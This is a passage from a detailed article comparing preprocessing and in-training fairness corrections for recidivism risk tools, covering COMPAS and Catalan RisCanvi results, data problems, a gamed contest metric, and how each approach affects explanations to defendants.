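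The table gives the size of each gap but not its direction. With both exponentiated gradient and the adversarial network, at least one of the two error-rate gaps must now run against white defendants. If both still ran against Black defendants, the gap in high-risk shares would be at least as large as the smaller error-rate gap. For exponentiated gradient, the gap in high-risk shares is 3.6 points, well below the smaller error-rate gap of 8.0 points. The adversarial network's gap in high-risk shares is also smaller than either of its error-rate gaps.

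### The Catalan results

The second dataset comes from RisCanvi, the risk assessment system in Catalonia's prisons. It covers 2,885 people released in 2015, of whom 464 had returned to prison by the end of 2019. The groups are native Catalonians and everyone else, according to *Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Recidivism Risk and Beyond* (Farayola, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments. The results therefore concern origin rather than race.

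| Correction, RisCanvi | Share labelled high risk | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.9 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 72% |
| Reweighing | 4.6 | 1.1 | 3.9 | 71% |
| Disparate impact remover | 7.9 | 5.6 | 6.7 | 71% |
| Exponentiated gradient | 8.2 | 13.5 | 8.3 | 71% |
| Adversarial network | 6.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 | 71% |

Reweighing was the only method that did not make the results worse. Exponentiated gradient increased every gap here, although it had cut the gap in high-risk shares in the Broward data from 25 percentage points to under 4.

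Some of these changes may be noise. A 30% test set contains about 140 people who returned to prison, and the true positive rates depend only on them. Even if they divide evenly between the two groups, the standard error of the gap is around 8 points. The uncorrected model had little disparity to remove, so sampling variation could account for a 2-point increase in the high-risk shares. The results show that a correction's success in Florida is weak evidence of how it will perform on a population with a smaller gap.

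Each method also ran at only one main setting. The adversary's weight, for example, was fixed at 0.2, so the results don't show whether another weight would have worked better in Catalonia. The base models differed too: the adversarial method used a neural network, and exponentiated gradient used logistic regression. The tables therefore compare particular configurations, and better tuning of any method could change the ranking.

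### Combining corrections

Farayola and colleagues argue mainly that corrections work better together. On the Broward data, using the disparate impact remover and then the adversarial network cut the gap in high-risk shares to 0.9 points, the lowest of any model in the study, with 67% accuracy. The remover alone had widened the gap.

On RisCanvi, the same pair left a gap of 7.6 points, larger than the uncorrected model's. The remover followed by exponentiated gradient had the largest disparity of these models and also the highest accuracy. It more than doubled the gap in high-risk shares, to 13.5 points, and tripled the gap in false positive rates, to 14.2 points, while accuracy rose to 73%.

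The researchers also added a final adjustment to the model's output. One version, equalized odds optimisation, changes some labels by group so that error rates match. It kept all three gaps at 4 percentage points or less on both datasets, whether used alone or after any other correction. The most reliable results therefore depended on adjusting the output, which requires knowing each person's race when scoring them and can assign labels at random. Adding earlier corrections narrowed the error-rate gaps on the Broward data by about one more point and recovered up to 2 points of accuracy.

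Reject option classification, an alternative output step, switches labels for people near the cutoff. When applied after the disparate impact remover, it left a Broward gap of 28.8 points, again worse than no correction. *Function Composition in Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that the effects of adding an output adjustment to an in-training correction depended on the dataset, and that the corrections reduced predictive performance.

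Some of Farayola and colleagues' combinations produce identical results. Adding reweighing before the adversarial network and the equalized odds adjustment changes none of the ten figures. Two other combinations show the same pattern. The later steps probably did not use the weights, so these rows cannot count as extra evidence for combining methods.

The list of best models is also incomplete. It is supposed to contain every model that no other model matches or beats on all measures. The Broward list leaves out the remover with the adversarial network, which belongs there because no model has a smaller gap in high-risk shares.

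The thesis also presents 95% confidence intervals as evidence of how stable the corrections are across runs. The interval for the Broward gap in high-risk shares is 4.5 to 11.3 points. However, its midpoint is the average of the study's 27 models, including the uncorrected one. The interval reflects how much the methods differ, so an agency cannot use it to estimate how much one method's result would vary if a developer retrained the model.

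### Earlier and larger comparisons

*A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018), one of the first broad comparisons, tested quantile repair, several in-training methods and other corrections on five datasets, two of them from Broward. It used the same ten random splits for every method, each with two thirds of the records for training. No method dominated on accuracy or fairness, and the fairness results varied surprisingly from split to split.

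The researchers also found that routine data preparation could change the ranking. Quantile repair followed by a support vector machine classifier was consistently more accurate when the protected attribute had two categories, such as "white" and "not white", than when it had several. They suspected that larger groups let the repair preserve more information. Accuracy may therefore be lower in a county with several large racial groups than in a two-group benchmark.

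*Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) reached a different conclusion about stability. It reported generally low variance over ten random splits of census income data, and similar results on other datasets. The two findings may be compatible, because a variation of 2 percentage points looks small in a broad survey of methods but is enough to reverse the ranking of two corrections that differ by 1 point.

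Individual training runs can differ much more. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) lists some runs of a single learning procedure in which the false positive rate was 10 percentage points higher for non-white people, and others in which it was nearly 4 points higher for white people. These models all had similar overall error rates. A developer who trained only one model could therefore honestly report bias against either group.

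Evidence from outside the standard benchmarks is less favourable to preprocessing. *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021) tested corrections on real policy problems and judged the preprocessing methods unreliable, because nobody could predict whether they would work in a given setting. The researchers could still obtain fair predictions without losing accuracy in the settings they studied. Reweighing has a better record in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023), where the researchers deliberately biased the training data by under-representing groups and distorting outcomes. The results of both reweighing and exponentiated gradient stayed stable as the added bias grew. This stability is useful when arrest records are skewed, but it does not show that either method recovers the true rate of reoffending.

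Even the larger benchmarks use a narrow range of datasets. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), a 2023 comparison of 17 methods used the five datasets supplied with one software toolkit, and only one of them, COMPAS, was about criminal justice. Researchers have since built FairGround, a broader collection of datasets, to make such tests more varied and easier to repeat.

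### Output adjustment as a baseline

A new correction should at least beat the simplest alternative, which is to train the most accurate model and then set a different cutoff for each racial group. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether preprocessing and in-training methods meet this standard. They trained 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks from US census survey data, each with 0.6 to 2.3 million records. They paired standard models with five corrections and tried 50 settings of each pairing.

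On every task, group-specific cutoffs on a single accurate model matched or beat all the other models at every level of disparity. Disparity meant the largest gap in true or false positive rates between any two of four racial groups. Among the corrections, exponentiated gradient and another in-training method did best. The two preprocessing methods, neither of which was Johndrow and Lum's, gave what Cruz and Hardt call "lacklustre" trade-offs. One of them, a learned representation, could achieve low disparity but lost a great deal of accuracy.

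Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier studies often made output adjustment look worse than it is because researchers usually forced it to equalize error rates exactly, while the methods they compared it with could leave a small gap. Researchers also applied it to a different and sometimes weaker model.

Their solution to the second problem is "unprocessing". Suppose a corrected model is 68% accurate with a 4-point gap, and an uncorrected one is 69% accurate with an 18-point gap. The analyst takes the corrected model's scores and chooses the cutoff for each group that gives the highest accuracy, ignoring disparity. If accuracy rises to 71%, the corrected model had better underlying scores than the uncorrected one. The analyst then sets new cutoffs on those same scores to bring the gap back to 4 points. If this version is 69% accurate, adjusting the output would have achieved the same gap as the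 original correction with one point more accuracy.

Under this procedure, the best underlying scores on three of the five tasks came from a model trained with one of the earlier corrections. Such a correction can therefore improve the scores, even if group-specific cutoffs control the disparity better.

An older theorem helps explain the main result by showing that if a model's scores are close to the best possible estimates of risk, adjusting its cutoffs is close to the best possible way to equalize error rates. Such scores are easier to achieve with very large census datasets than with a few thousand court records. Cruz and Hardt used no recidivism data, so their result is a strong prediction for risk tools but still needs testing on them.

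The baseline is useful even where an agency cannot legally use race in scoring, because a developer can still calculate its accuracy on historical records. If, at a 4-point gap, group-specific cutoffs reach 69% accuracy and the best model that scores without race reaches 67%, the 2-point difference estimates the accuracy lost to the legal restriction.

### What is wrong with the Broward data

Cruz and Hardt left out COMPAS, citing severe problems with how the data were gathered. Those problems affect almost every comparison of the two approaches on recidivism.

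Studies that report results on "the COMPAS dataset" often use data on different sets of people. Friedler and colleagues kept 6,167 records, Agarwal and colleagues kept 7,918, and Wadsworth and colleagues used 10,443. Farayola and colleagues used 5,278, the same number as Mishler and colleagues used to test output adjustment. Mishler and colleagues' data covered 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, divided equally between training and testing.

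The features also differ. Johndrow and Lum used six facts about age, sex and criminal history, while Farayola and colleagues' prepared data also include the COMPAS rating of low, medium or high. A model that uses this rating relies on Northpointe's secret formula, so the experiment partly tests how well a correction can repair COMPAS.

These differences make it impossible to rank the best-known results for each approach. Johndrow and Lum's preprocessing lowered AUC by 0.01 and Wadsworth and colleagues' adversary lowered it by 0.02, but the two studies used different types of model, features and splits. Johndrow and Lum also compared three racial groups and aimed to equalize the whole distribution of scores, whereas Wadsworth and colleagues compared two groups and judged the result mainly by labels at one cutoff. A difference of 0.01 in AUC could also arise by chance in a test set of about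 2,000 people.

The processing error that *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* identifies is more serious for new models than for the original dispute. ProPublica required two years of follow-up for people with no new arrest but not for people who had one, so those assessed too late for a full follow-up stayed in the file only if they were rearrested. The resulting excess of rearrested people barely affected the error rates, which ProPublica calculated separately for people with and without a new arrest. But a model trained on the file overestimates the probability of rearrest, so more people cross a cutoff of 0.5. Some later researchers rebuilt the data from ProPublica's original database and may have avoided the error without mentioning it, which is another reason results may not match across studies.

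The timing of some arrests is also uncertain. In *New paper* and other blog posts on forecasting recidivism, Wheeler noticed many new offences recorded almost immediately after the COMPAS assessment. Some of them may have happened before it, so Wheeler counted only recidivism after the first 30 days. If an offence from before the assessment is counted as new, a model can appear to predict something that had already happened.

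Cruz and Hardt also cite a broader criticism in *It's COMPASlicated* by Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), which argues that risk assessment datasets contain too many measurement errors and biases to serve as a neutral test of algorithms. The paper adds that judges have discretion over how to use a score, so a smaller gap in predictions may not produce a smaller gap in detention. On this view, an agency would need data on judges' decisions to learn whether a correction changes outcomes, because even a perfectly cleaned Broward file could show only that it changes predictions.

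### Winning a fairness prize by labelling nobody high risk

A bad measure can spoil a comparison even when the data are sound. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, held a contest to forecast rearrests among people on parole in Georgia. It offered separate prizes for forecasts that were both accurate and racially fair. Wheeler, who won several prizes with Gio Circo, gives the formula for the fairness score:

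(1 − Brier score) × (1 − gap in false positive rates)

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The gap is between Black and white people, and anyone with a predicted probability of at least 0.5 counted as high risk.

Wheeler and Circo capped every prediction just below 0.5. This labelled nobody high risk, so neither group had any false positives and the gap between their false positive rates was zero. Mohler and Porter did much the same.

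The cap reduced accuracy very little. If a person's true risk is 60%, predicting 50% raises the expected squared error by (0.6 − 0.5)², or 0.01. If this happens for one person in ten, the Brier score rises by 0.001. Wheeler estimates that the actual increase was 0.001 to 0.002.

The reward could be much larger. Suppose an uncapped model has a Brier score of 0.190 and a 3-point gap in false positive rates. Its fairness score is 0.810 × 0.97, or 0.786. Capping its predictions might raise the Brier score to 0.192 but would remove the gap, raising the fairness score to 0.808, even though the capped model would be useless for deciding who needs closer supervision.

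Capping predictions below the high-risk cutoff also satisfies statistical parity and equalized odds, because nobody in any group is labelled high risk. The cap would barely change AUC, since it affects only the order of people at the top of the ranking. Wheeler suggests adding a penalty for the gap to the Brier score instead of multiplying the two terms. That would make the trade-off easier to set, but a capped model would still avoid the penalty because it has no gap. The contest needed a cutoff that would label a realistic number of people high risk, or a minimum share of future arrests that a model had to identify.

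Chance also played a large part in the rankings. Wheeler trained two models on 1,000 random splits of the contest data and found that the Brier score typically varied by about 0.002. The top four small teams in one category had scores between 0.1916 and 0.1922. In a simulation based on the variation between splits, the leader came first 43% of the time and the fourth-placed team 10%.

### How to run a fair comparison

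A developer choosing between preprocessing and in-training debiasing needs to compare versions that differ only in the correction. Both versions need the same people, outcome, features and type of model, and the same rule on whether the model may use race when scoring. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of in-training methods, attributes much of the disagreement between published results to inconsistent data preparation and splits.

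Using the same splits for both models also makes small differences easier to detect. In Wheeler's experiment, the two models' Brier scores had a correlation of 0.9, because a split that was hard for one was usually hard for the other. With a standard deviation of 0.002 for each model's score, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of about 0.0009 on shared splits, compared with 0.0028 on separate splits.

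The developer then chooses one fairness criterion and the share of people the tool will label high risk. Fixing that share prevents a model from appearing fair by flagging almost nobody. If a probation service can supervise 30% of people closely, every model should flag 30%.

The developer should compare the accuracy of the two approaches at the same disparity, because a model with 67% accuracy and a 4-point gap is not clearly better or worse than one with 68% and a 9-point gap. This means training models with each correction at many strengths, plotting accuracy against the gap, and comparing the curves at the largest gap the agency will accept. The plot should also include the uncorrected model and the version with group-specific cutoffs.

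Each point on the curves needs an uncertainty interval. Repeating the whole procedure, including the preprocessing, over many splits and random seeds shows how often one correction beats the other. Reporting an interval for the difference between the two corrections is better than reporting a separate interval for each. Repeated splits reuse the same people, so they cannot make up for a small dataset. If about 40% of each group is labelled high risk, measuring the gap between the groups to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 4,600 test records per group, which is more than Farayola and colleagues' entire Broward dataset could provide.

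The developer then checks calibration by group in each band of scores, because two corrections with the same accuracy and parity gap may differ in how much their scores overstate or understate a particular group's risk to a judge. The full results should include false positive and false negative rates and show which group has the higher rate, since a gap that has reversed can look like one that has only shrunk.

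The last test uses data from another place or a later year. Farayola and colleagues trained new models for Catalonia, which tests whether their method works elsewhere, but an agency buying a tool needs to know whether the finished model does. To test that, the developer should freeze the model, and any adjustment of the features, before scoring the new population. ProPublica's uncorrected file is unsuitable even for a simple test across time, because it includes people assessed after the follow-up cutoff in 2014 only if they were rearrested. A false positive rate is the share of people not rearrested who were labeled high risk, so it could not be calculated on those later cases for any racial group.

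## Explaining one defendant's score under each approach

If two corrections do about equally well on accuracy and disparity, an agency can reasonably pick the one that is easier to explain. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) argues against preprocessing on this ground. The researchers built readable risk models for Broward County and Kentucky but did not correct them for race, because many corrections rely on transformations that people cannot interpret. They write that preprocessing "shreds the data's natural meaning" and that no later step can make the model readable again. They call changes to the training loss the most promising option, but say that making a model both fair and readable this way would require new algorithms.

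### The case for leaving features alone

An explanation of a defendant's score identifies which features raised it, by how much, and what would have changed it. If the features are facts from the person's file, counsel can check each of them, even when the weights are surprising. If a statistical procedure produced the features, even a one-page points table explains the score using quantities that neither counsel nor client has ever come across. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) makes the general point that models are "only as interpretable as their features".

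Their evidence comes partly from child welfare offices, where screeners decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. The screeners saw a risk score from 1 to 20, produced by a simple linear model, and a list of how much each feature contributed to it. Most of their confusion and distrust came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. One feature read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". If wording like that can confuse a trained social worker, a count of arrests that never happened is unlikely to be clearer.

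But Wang and colleagues did not test their claim. The preprocessing method they cite is Zemel and colleagues' learned representation, whose new variables need not correspond to anything in the file. "Shreds" fairly describes that method, but it is too strong for an adjustment that turns four prior arrests into three. The child welfare study also shows that keeping features as recorded does not make them clear. People had chosen those features by hand and written them in ordinary words, and the features still confused the screeners.

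### Two people with four prior arrests

The two defendants in the earlier example of race-adjusted counts each have four prior arrests. One belongs to group A, whose members tend to have longer records, and the other to group B. Suppose a risk model uses only this feature:

log odds of a new arrest = −1.5 + 0.3 × prior arrests

Four arrests give log odds of −0.3, which is a probability of 43% for both defendants.

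Johndrow and Lum's preprocessing usually changes the group A defendant's arrest count to three, and sometimes to two. It changes the group B defendant's count to five or six. A developer would normally refit the rule to the adjusted data, but holding the rule fixed isolates the effect of the adjustment. Three arrests give a score of 35% and two give 29%, so the group A defendant's score averages 34%. Five arrests give 50% and six give 57%, so the group B defendant's score averages 55%.

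In-training debiasing changes the rule instead. Suppose a fairness penalty halves the weight on prior arrests, and training raises the constant to compensate:

log odds of a new arrest = −0.9 + 0.15 × prior arrests

Both defendants still score 43%. An agency that wanted to be honest could tell them the following:

- **Preprocessing, group A:** "Your estimated risk is 34%. Your file lists four prior arrests, but we counted two or three, because people of your race here tend to have longer records."
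- **Preprocessing, group B:** "Your estimated risk is 55%. Your file lists four prior arrests, but we counted five or six, because people of your race here tend to have shorter records."
- **In-training debiasing, either group:** "Your estimated risk is 43%, based on your four prior arrests. With three, it would have been 39%."

The in-training explanation is the easiest to give and check, but the two corrections have achieved different things. If a score of 50% or more counts as high risk, the shares labelled high risk are as follows.

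| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 40% | 20% |
| Preprocessing, with averaged scores | 28% | 28% |
| In-training debiasing, with the weight halved | 34% | 16% |

A score from a model with only one feature is simple to explain, but correcting that model during training leaves almost the whole gap in place. Training can do little except shrink the feature's weight, and the weight would have to reach zero to close the gap. With more features, training has more ways to reduce the gap. Wadsworth and colleagues' adversarial network cut a 21-point gap to 2 points without changing any feature, but nobody could explain one of its scores in two short sentences.

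### Putting the explanations through the four tests

A model passes the record test if counsel can find its inputs in the file. The in-training model passes because it uses the four arrests recorded there. The preprocessed model fails because the file does not contain the values three, five or six, and simple arithmetic on the record does not produce them.

A mistake in the client's recorded race would now change the score more than most mistakes in the criminal record. If the sheriff's office had recorded the group B defendant as group A, the score would be 34% instead of 55%. Deleting two of the four arrests would lower the score only from 55% to 38%.

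A defence expert needs two numbers, the constant and the weight, to recompute the in-training score. The preprocessed score also requires the defendant's race, the distribution of arrests in that racial group, the pooled distribution and the software's random numbers. Without the random numbers, an expert who averaged 50 fresh draws for the group B defendant would usually get between 54% and 56%. That is close, but the difference could matter to a defendant near a cutoff.

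An agency could remove this uncertainty by using the exact probability of each adjusted count instead of drawing at random. This is easy with one feature but much harder when the developer has adjusted six features in a chain, because each random draw affects the ones that follow.

The reason test asks what happens if the stated reason changes. Suppose one of the four arrests belongs to someone else, and counsel gets it removed:

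| Score | With four arrests | With three |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 43% | 35% |
| Preprocessing, group A | 34% | 28% |
| Preprocessing, group B | 55% | 44% |
| In-training debiasing | 43% | 39% |

After preprocessing, the same clerical error changes the group B defendant's score by about 10 points and the group A defendant's by about 6. A vendor can still pass the test, but has to provide a separate statement for each racial group, while one statement covers everyone under the in-training model.

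Preprocessing does better on the correction test. The agency can tell each defendant that the uncorrected score was 43%, that the adjustment moved it to 34% or 55%, and that race was the reason. The in-training explanation above does not mention a correction. To include it, the agency would have to keep an uncorrected model and score the defendant with both models.

Even then the comparison can mislead. The two rules agree at four arrests, so these defendants would hear that the correction had made no difference to them, although it changes other people's scores a lot. The score rises from 18% to 29% for someone with no prior arrests and falls from 82% to 65% for someone with ten. Halving the weight lowers scores for people with long records and raises them for people with short ones, whatever their race, so a member of group A with no prior arrests gets a higher score from a correction meant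 to help group A.

### A readable adjustment and its price

Johndrow and Lum point out that features adjusted separately stay readable, which is one reply to the objection about meaning. A race-adjusted count of prior arrests can be stated as a person's rank within their group. The group B defendant has more prior arrests than 72% of group B, and the group A defendant has more than 48% of group A. If the county published the tables, counsel could check both figures.

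Some people would find that a better explanation than the in-training one because it shows the disputed policy. An agency that adjusts for race has to say so, and a defendant or legislator can then object. That is harder with the in-training approach, because a reduced weight looks like any other weight in the model.

Features adjusted one at a time can still reveal race in combination. In Johndrow and Lum's simulation, one group's predictions still had a much longer tail of high values after adjustment. A gap there is especially harmful because people with those scores are the ones a high-risk cutoff flags.

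Chaining the adjustments solves this but makes the values much harder to explain, because each one depends on every feature adjusted before it. Age came first in the Broward chain and sex last, so a defendant's adjusted sex depends on race, age and four counts of past charges, plus a random draw. A wrong date of birth can change the adjusted value of every later feature, so counsel could not trace its effect by looking at age alone.

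Here Wang and colleagues' criticism is close to right. A judge can follow "race-adjusted prior arrests" but probably not "prior arrests relative to people of the same race and the same race-adjusted age", and prior arrests are only the second variable in the chain. A developer who wants to use preprocessing therefore has to choose between a value people can understand and a strong guarantee of parity.

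Other researchers have tried to make that choice less stark. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* (Cerrato, Vallenas Coronel and colleagues, 2022) describes neural networks that output a correction for each feature, in the feature's own units, and add it to the recorded value. In the example, this would show an average change of −1.2 arrests for the group A defendant and +1.6 for the group B defendant. Cerrato and colleagues report negligible losses in fairness and performance when they constrained four existing methods to work this way.

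Their networks calculate the correction from the features, so two people with identical files can receive the same correction. That removes the most awkward part of the explanations above, where equal records led to different counts. But the display shows only how far the network moved each value and doesn't explain why.

*Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization* (2019) describes a simpler method that removes only the linear correlation between each feature and the protected attribute. With two racial groups, this shifts a feature's value by the same amount for everyone in a group. It involves no random draws, so an expert can redo the calculation by hand. The paper, which includes tests on COMPAS data, describes the features as "minimally affected" and therefore still interpretable. It also acknowledges that nonlinear correlations remain. Shifting a group's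 average does not change the spread or shape of its data, so a flexible model could still infer race.

Another option is to translate the finished rule instead of the person's data. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) acknowledges that preprocessing may make variables harder to interpret, and maps its rules back to the original values separately for each group. In the example, the translated rule would label defendants high-risk if they had seven or more prior arrests in group A, or four or more in group B. That rule is easy to understand, and a lawyer would recognise it as a different standard for each race.

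### What developers gain from unchanged features

Developers also have their own reasons to keep features as recorded, the most basic being to catch data errors. Suppose a typing mistake gives a new defendant an age of 7. A developer looking at the recorded inputs would notice at once. Johndrow and Lum's adjustment would place this person at the bottom of the age ranking and replace the 7 with the youngest age in the pooled data, so the model would receive what looks like an ordinary 18-year-old.

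A careful agency can check the recorded data before adjusting it, so this is a drawback but not a fatal flaw. But the agency then has to keep both the original and adjusted versions of every record and be able to match them. In a cybersecurity project, Zytek and colleagues found that analysts got more use out of the original activity logs than the features calculated from them, and that the hard part was tracing a feature back to the right log entries. A developer debugging a strange risk score has to do the same kind of tracing, and a chain of random adjustments adds more steps.

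Changes over time are also easier to see in recorded features. Wang and colleagues found that age appeared in almost all of their simplest Broward models but in none of the Kentucky ones. They also cite a study in which the average age of people arrested in New York State rose by two years between 1990 and 2010. They conclude that developers should build models for each place and update them regularly.

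With preprocessing, the agency has to maintain the adjustment to the data as well as the model. If it never updates the adjustment, it ranks new defendants against an old population. If it updates the adjustment every year, four arrests might be adjusted to three one year and two the next, and a person's score could change even though their file had not.

Reason codes also work well when the features are unchanged. These are short standard statements of what raised a score most, such as "number of prior arrests". The codes can stay the same when the developer retrains the model, but their order may change. In *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, Anderson and Visweswaran (2025) applied Agarwal and colleagues' repeated-fitting method to COMPAS data, aiming for equalized odds. They ranked nine features by importance before and after the correction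 using SHAP, a common form of feature attribution, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature.

| Model | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.95 |
| XGBoost (a series of decision trees) | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 0.85 |
| Neural network | 0.67 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the order of the features had not changed. With nine features, three swaps between neighbours would give 0.95. The correlation would fall to roughly 0.67 if the most important feature dropped to seventh place and the six below it each moved up one. So a developer using logistic regression could keep nearly the same reason codes after the correction, while one using a neural network would have to write new explanations for many defendants. The network's accuracy also fell from 74% to 65%, so it may simply have become a different and worse model.

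The two-defendant example also makes unchanged features look better than they might in a more complex model. A one-feature logistic model gives four arrests the same weight for everyone, but a complex model might not. Del Prete, Mashaallah and Amato, in *Uncertainty and Explainability for Equitable Recidivism Prediction*, trained a transformer, a type of neural network, on COMPAS data with no fairness correction. The increase in risk attributed to the same number of prior offences, such as three to five, was larger for Black defendants than for white ones. The transformer was barely more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.719 compared with 0.713.

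### What happens when people read the explanations

A direct test would show people the same defendant's score corrected under each approach, put a mistake in the file, and see who could find the mistake and work out how it affected the score. Experiments so far have been less direct.

The closest study is *Explaining Models*, by Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019). They trained one logistic regression on the original Broward data and another on data changed by optimized preprocessing, the method that limits how much any person's record can change. Each of 160 online workers in the United States saw six cases from one of the two models, with one of four styles of explanation, and rated on a seven-point scale whether the software had made its prediction fairly.

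Workers rated the model trained on preprocessed data as fairer. This is weak evidence about adjusted features because race was an input to both models. Preprocessing cut the weight on being Black from 0.177 to −0.036, so workers may have noticed only that race now had little weight. The researchers asked whether the process seemed fair. They did not ask whether people could understand or contest an adjusted value, and they did not include in-training debiasing.

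Some explanations shown to the workers described what would have changed the prediction, such as that a defendant would have been predicted not to reoffend "if Nolan had been 'Caucasian'". Among workers who thought it unfair to use race, this kind of statement lowered fairness ratings the most. The group B defendant is owed the same kind of statement, that with the same record in group A, the score would have been 34%. About a third of the workers considered the use of race fair or neutral, and they did not rate the model trained on the original data as less fair.

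Nguyen and colleagues describe another experiment in which most laypeople wanted race, sex and age kept out of a risk model's inputs. An adjustment that needs the defendant's race for every score would be hard to justify to them, even if it is meant to remove the influence of race.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether explaining a model's bias to people makes their decisions fairer. In the experiment, 48 laypeople decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles were based on COMPAS data. They decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation plus a chart of how much each feature contributed to the AI's bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 with the recommendation,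 and 11 with the recommendation and chart. Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%.

The study's design could have produced the whole effect. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and the researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction. Smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance. Someone with no racial bias who got 60% of decisions right would show an average gap of about 27 points with 8 decisions, 19 with 16 and 14 with 32. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged the unequal numbers harmless, but these figures are so close to their results that the study can't show that the charts helped. The recommendations and charts were also simulated, so participants weren't learning about a real model.

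Charts may not be the best format for explaining a score. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under EU data protection law, some participants found SHAP plots confusing or potentially misleading, and one preferred written text. Others thought the plots would at least help a person see where to ask further questions. One remarked that people could contest a decision even if they didn't understand the explanation. Unchanged features are better for contesting a decision, because counsel can see from "prior arrests: 4" which page of the file to open.

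Online studies of laypeople are a poor guide to how courts behave. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that participants in existing lab studies receive only consistent information that is relevant to risk, while judges hear much more.

There is little evidence from judges. Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022), in *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, interviewed eight sitting judges in two states that use the Public Safety Assessment. The judges talked through invented cases, then saw statements of how the tool's recommendation would differ if one fact were different. They at first mistook these statements for facts about the case, and later ignored them. One judge, shown what the tool would recommend if the defendant had one failure to appear instead of two, concluded that the defendant now had only one. The researchers gave the last four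 judges more training, but the confusion persisted.

A report that lists "race-adjusted prior arrests: 6" could lead judges to make the same mistake. Yacoby and colleagues warn that detaining someone because a judge mistook a hypothetical conviction for a real one would probably violate due process, and two arrests that never happened raise a similar concern. The judges also said they paid more attention to the charge and the recorded risk factors than to the scores, so listing an adjusted count among those factors would put it where they look first. An agency that uses preprocessing should keep adjusted values out of the list of facts and label them clearly wherever they appear. Zytek and colleagues came to a similar view after working with satellite engineers, who needed to know which readings were real and which the software had filled in.

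## When unchanged features give a misleading explanation

In-training debiasing leaves the features unchanged, so every value matches the defendant's file and a judge isn't confused by arrests that never happened. But it changes the weights, which people normally interpret as showing how features relate to risk. If prior arrests raise the score, they assume that people with more arrests are rearrested more often. That assumption can be wrong after debiasing, because training may give a feature a large weight only because it helps close the racial gap.

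### A proxy that cancels the gap

This example applies the earlier rule, log odds = −1.5 + 0.3 × prior arrests, to two groups of equal size. Group A averages four prior arrests and group B averages two, so group A's average log odds are 0.6 higher. A second feature, *z*, is 1 for people booked at the county's older jail, who make up 60% of group A and 20% of group B, and 0 for everyone else. Among people with the same number of prior arrests, the jail makes no difference to rearrest, so ordinary training would give *z* a weight of zero.

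Suppose the developer now requires equal average log odds. A weight of *w* on *z* changes the gap by 0.4*w*, and 0.6 + 0.4*w* is zero when *w* is −1.5:

log odds of a new arrest = −1.5 + 0.3 × prior arrests − 1.5 × *z*

A person with four prior arrests now scores 43% if *z* is 0 and 14% if *z* is 1, whatever their race. Being booked at the older jail offsets the effect of five prior arrests. Training would also raise the constant to keep the average score realistic, which would increase both percentages, but the odds when *z* is 0 would still be about 4.5 times the odds when *z* is 1.

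The correction also misses many of the people it is meant to help. The 40% of group A with *z* = 0 get no reduction, while 20% of group B get the full reduction. Within group A, someone with eight prior arrests and *z* = 1 scores 35%, lower than someone with four arrests and *z* = 0.

Training has good reason to use *z*. Without it, the only way to close the gap is to cut the weight on arrests to zero, which would give everyone the same score. Among all linear rules that equalize the two averages, the one that changes people's log odds least, in mean squared terms, has a simple form:

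corrected log odds = original log odds − *k* × (race as predicted from the features) + constant

The prediction is the best linear estimate of race, and *k* is the value that closes the gap. So a model that never receives a person's race can still contain an estimate of it. If, within each group, prior arrests have a standard deviation of four and are unrelated to *z*, this rule makes about three quarters of the correction through *z*.

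| Rule | Weight on prior arrests | Weight on *z* | Gap in average log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Correction through *z* alone | 0.30 | −1.50 | 0 |
| Smallest overall change | 0.23 | −1.14 | 0 |
| *z* removed, weight on arrests halved | 0.15 | none | 0.30 |

Under the second rule, the agency could tell the first defendant: "Your estimated risk is 43%, based on your four prior arrests and the jail where officers booked you. At the older jail it would have been 14%." That explanation passes the record test because both facts are in the file, the recomputation test because an expert can redo the sum, and the reason test because changing the jail would change the score.

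The defendant will then ask why the jail matters. It matters because members of group A are booked there more often, and the model uses that to lower the group's average score. The second defendant could be told the same, and also that people with four prior arrests have a 43% chance of rearrest at either jail. A judge who took 14% as that person's risk would be badly misled. Only the correction test, which requires the uncorrected score, reveals this.

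### Long hair and graduate admissions

Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, made the general argument. They examine methods that use the protected attribute in training but not in scoring, which they call disparate learning processes. Such methods promise equal results without treating anyone differently because of their group. The paper disputes this in three steps:

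1. If the other features correlate with group membership, the model treats the groups differently after all, but indirectly.
2. If those features reveal membership only partly, the model discriminates *within* each group, according to how typical of the group a person looks.
3. In general, the method gives up more accuracy for the same parity than separate cutoffs for each group would.

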